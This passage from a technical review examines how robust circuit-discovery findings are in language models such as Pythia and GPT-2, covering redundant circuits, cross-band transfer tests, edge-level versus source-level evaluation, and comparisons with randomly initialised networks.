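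But circuits for the same band also differed greatly. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three extractions, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to extract the others.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of how this can happen. Components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The output stays correct if we set just one of them to zero. By the usual test, A alone, B alone, and A and B together are all perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are the same size.

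We can tell the circuits apart with another intervention, forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The system then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention.

The same choice arises wherever a model has redundant routes, such as the backup heads in the name circuit or the alternative paths for recalling a fact. Once ACDC has removed one route, it has to keep the other, so a small difference between prompts can determine which one remains.

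### Testing the edges that differ

Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges selected for one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the selected band.

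The paper defines the added edges as unique to one band, but this doesn't fit its other results. Adding them closes the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, while a separate analysis found that edges unique to one band add almost nothing. The experiment probably added every edge in the band's circuit that wasn't already among the common edges, including many that other bands share. If so, it mostly confirms that whole circuits transfer.

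Testing for a shared core is more informative. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core, meaning the edges common to all five conditions, recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The strict core does badly because, as in the A and B example, if ACDC sometimes keeps A and sometimes B, neither appears in every circuit.

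The researchers also patched the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in models larger than 70M parameters, and patches between prompts from the same band worked equally well. But the best layer was often near the end, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain the answer. The results therefore show that the models represent the answer the same way across bands, but are weaker evidence of how they find it.

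The models did reach their final prediction later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). They can therefore finish the same job at different depths on different prompts, which is another reason not to define a stage by layer number.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

How faithful a circuit looks depends on which edges the test leaves intact. Take an invented model with two routes from A to the output:

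```
A → B → output
A → C → output
```

Suppose the discovery method selects only A → B and C → output. An edge-level test keeps those two edges and corrupts the rest. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of A and C, because each has at least one selected outgoing edge.

| Edge | Selected? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | yes | intact | intact |
| B → output | no | corrupted | corrupted |
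| A → C | no | corrupted | intact |
| C → output | yes | intact | intact |

In the edge-level test, neither route is complete, so the circuit fails. The source-level test restores A → C, which completes the lower route, so the circuit appears to work even though the method never selected that edge.

Makou and colleagues measured this inflation on the edges common to all five conditions. It was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%.

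A source-level test is still reasonable for a claim about which components matter. The 26-head name circuit's 87% faithfulness therefore supports its list of heads, but it doesn't test the connections between them. The evidence for those connections comes from path patching.

### A positive control, a second task and the limits

To check that the transfer tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention in the later layers damaged only copying, while ablating the MLPs damaged only the memorised rule.

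On these six models, the same procedure found clear differences. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the procedure can detect two separate mechanisms, but the researchers built this case to separate them sharply. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart.

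They also repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model predicts "is" or "are" after a distracting noun. Gains transferred between bands at 94% to 99%, and edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. On this task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four models transfer was better from common words to rare ones. The asymmetry in the copying task therefore seems to come from circuit size rather than a general need for extra machinery. In one model, Pythia-410M, circuits had a small but significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band.

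These tests could miss two kinds of specialisation. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share it. Two bands could also send different features through the same head, as happens in the name circuit's prompt families. The tests rule out a large difference in which components the bands need, but not every difference in what those components do.

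### Other circuits for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits by penalising any edge that an earlier circuit had used. On the name task in GPT-2, they found two circuits that always chose the right name and shared only 96 of 2,351 edges. A set of twenty circuits had 11 edges in common.

They argue that such alternatives are all active when the model runs normally, but one of their circuits is a reason for caution. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model still chose the right name in 86.7% of sentences. In the intact model, however, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which means it lowers the right name's score.

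The likely explanation is that the head suppresses the wrong name more because that name occurs twice. The circuit cuts off the input to the head's queries and keys, so the head should attend about equally to every earlier token, and it suppresses the words it attends to. A circuit can thus perform a task in isolation by a method that the full model barely uses.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) questions whether different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale ran circuit discovery on the name task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Forty-eight percent of the circuits lay mainly in early layers, and 44% lay mainly in late layers.

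If these circuits did the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest were about as accurate as guessing, so we wouldn't expect those to agree. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their low kappa mainly reflects a few errors that fell on different sentences. The result is good evidence that the circuits aren't equivalent, but weak evidence that they reach correct answers by different mechanisms.

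In Mahale's comparison of settings, circuits disagreed on their main layers or their size in 73.2% of pairs. Using the same sample of prompts reduced this only to 73.1%, but using the same score reduced it to 59.4%. Repeating an extraction on new prompts, with everything else unchanged, would therefore miss most of the variation.

### Stable roles with changing members

These results suggest separating the claim that a model performs some step from the claim that a particular set of components performs it. In the copying circuits, the role was more stable than the edges. The previous-token heads and induction heads were concentrated in the common core, while the edges that varied came more often from heads that attend diffusely or mostly to the first token.

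A circuit's members can also change during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. By the end of training, ten neurons at the subject responded to plural nouns, head 13.7 carried the information to the final token, and eight neurons there affected the choice of verb. Earlier, heads 15.7 and 15.2 had carried most of this information. The model's accuracy stayed high while 13.7 took over, and many of the neurons that had worked with 15.7 switched to 13.7.

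To support a list of circuit members, Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit on the other conditions. Mahale's results suggest also varying the score and the type of ablation. None of these studies applied transfer tests to individual stages. To do so, one could insert the induction heads from one extraction into a circuit from another and check whether the later heads still receive the input they depend on.

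### Where attribution rankings agree

Researchers often choose the members of a stage from a ranking, so it matters whether different rankings agree. Yao and colleagues compared two versions of a gradient method for scoring neurons, only one of which includes effects that pass through later MLPs. The rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. An overlap of 356 is still far above chance, since random sets of 1,024 would share fewer than ten.

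The disagreement had little effect on the conclusions. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings, and both showed the circuit becoming more concentrated during training. A small group of strong components can therefore be fairly robust to the choice of method, but large groups of weak components, such as the evidence carriers in the introspection circuit, depend more on the lower part of a ranking, where that choice matters most.

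Methods can also select different edges and still lead to the same conclusion. When Makou and colleagues repeated the copying experiment with a gradient method, the resulting circuits overlapped with the ACDC circuits by only 0.28 to 0.60. The gradient circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach at least half of the model's accuracy. Like the ACDC circuits, they showed no consistent advantage on their own band.

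### Plausible findings in untrained networks

A repeatable finding can still be unrelated to what a model learned. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

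The paper describes similar results for neural networks with random weights. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early language model. They did better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network passes on some information about which words it received, which a probe can use. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies, but only at the middle layers.

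The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use an early training checkpoint, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. The paper also recommends reporting a finding's uncertainty and, where several explanations fit equally well, all of them.

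Makou and colleagues used a different control, comparing each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size from the same trained model. Every circuit beat the random sets. This shows that ACDC's selection matters, but it doesn't show that the structure results from training. That limitation matters little for copying, because an untrained network can't do the task. It matters more for circuits built from learned features, since earlier work found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers too.

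But comparison with random networks doesn't solve the problem of multiple circuits. If a trained model has two sufficient routes, like A and B, a circuit containing either one could pass the test. Showing that the model has both would still require intervening on each.
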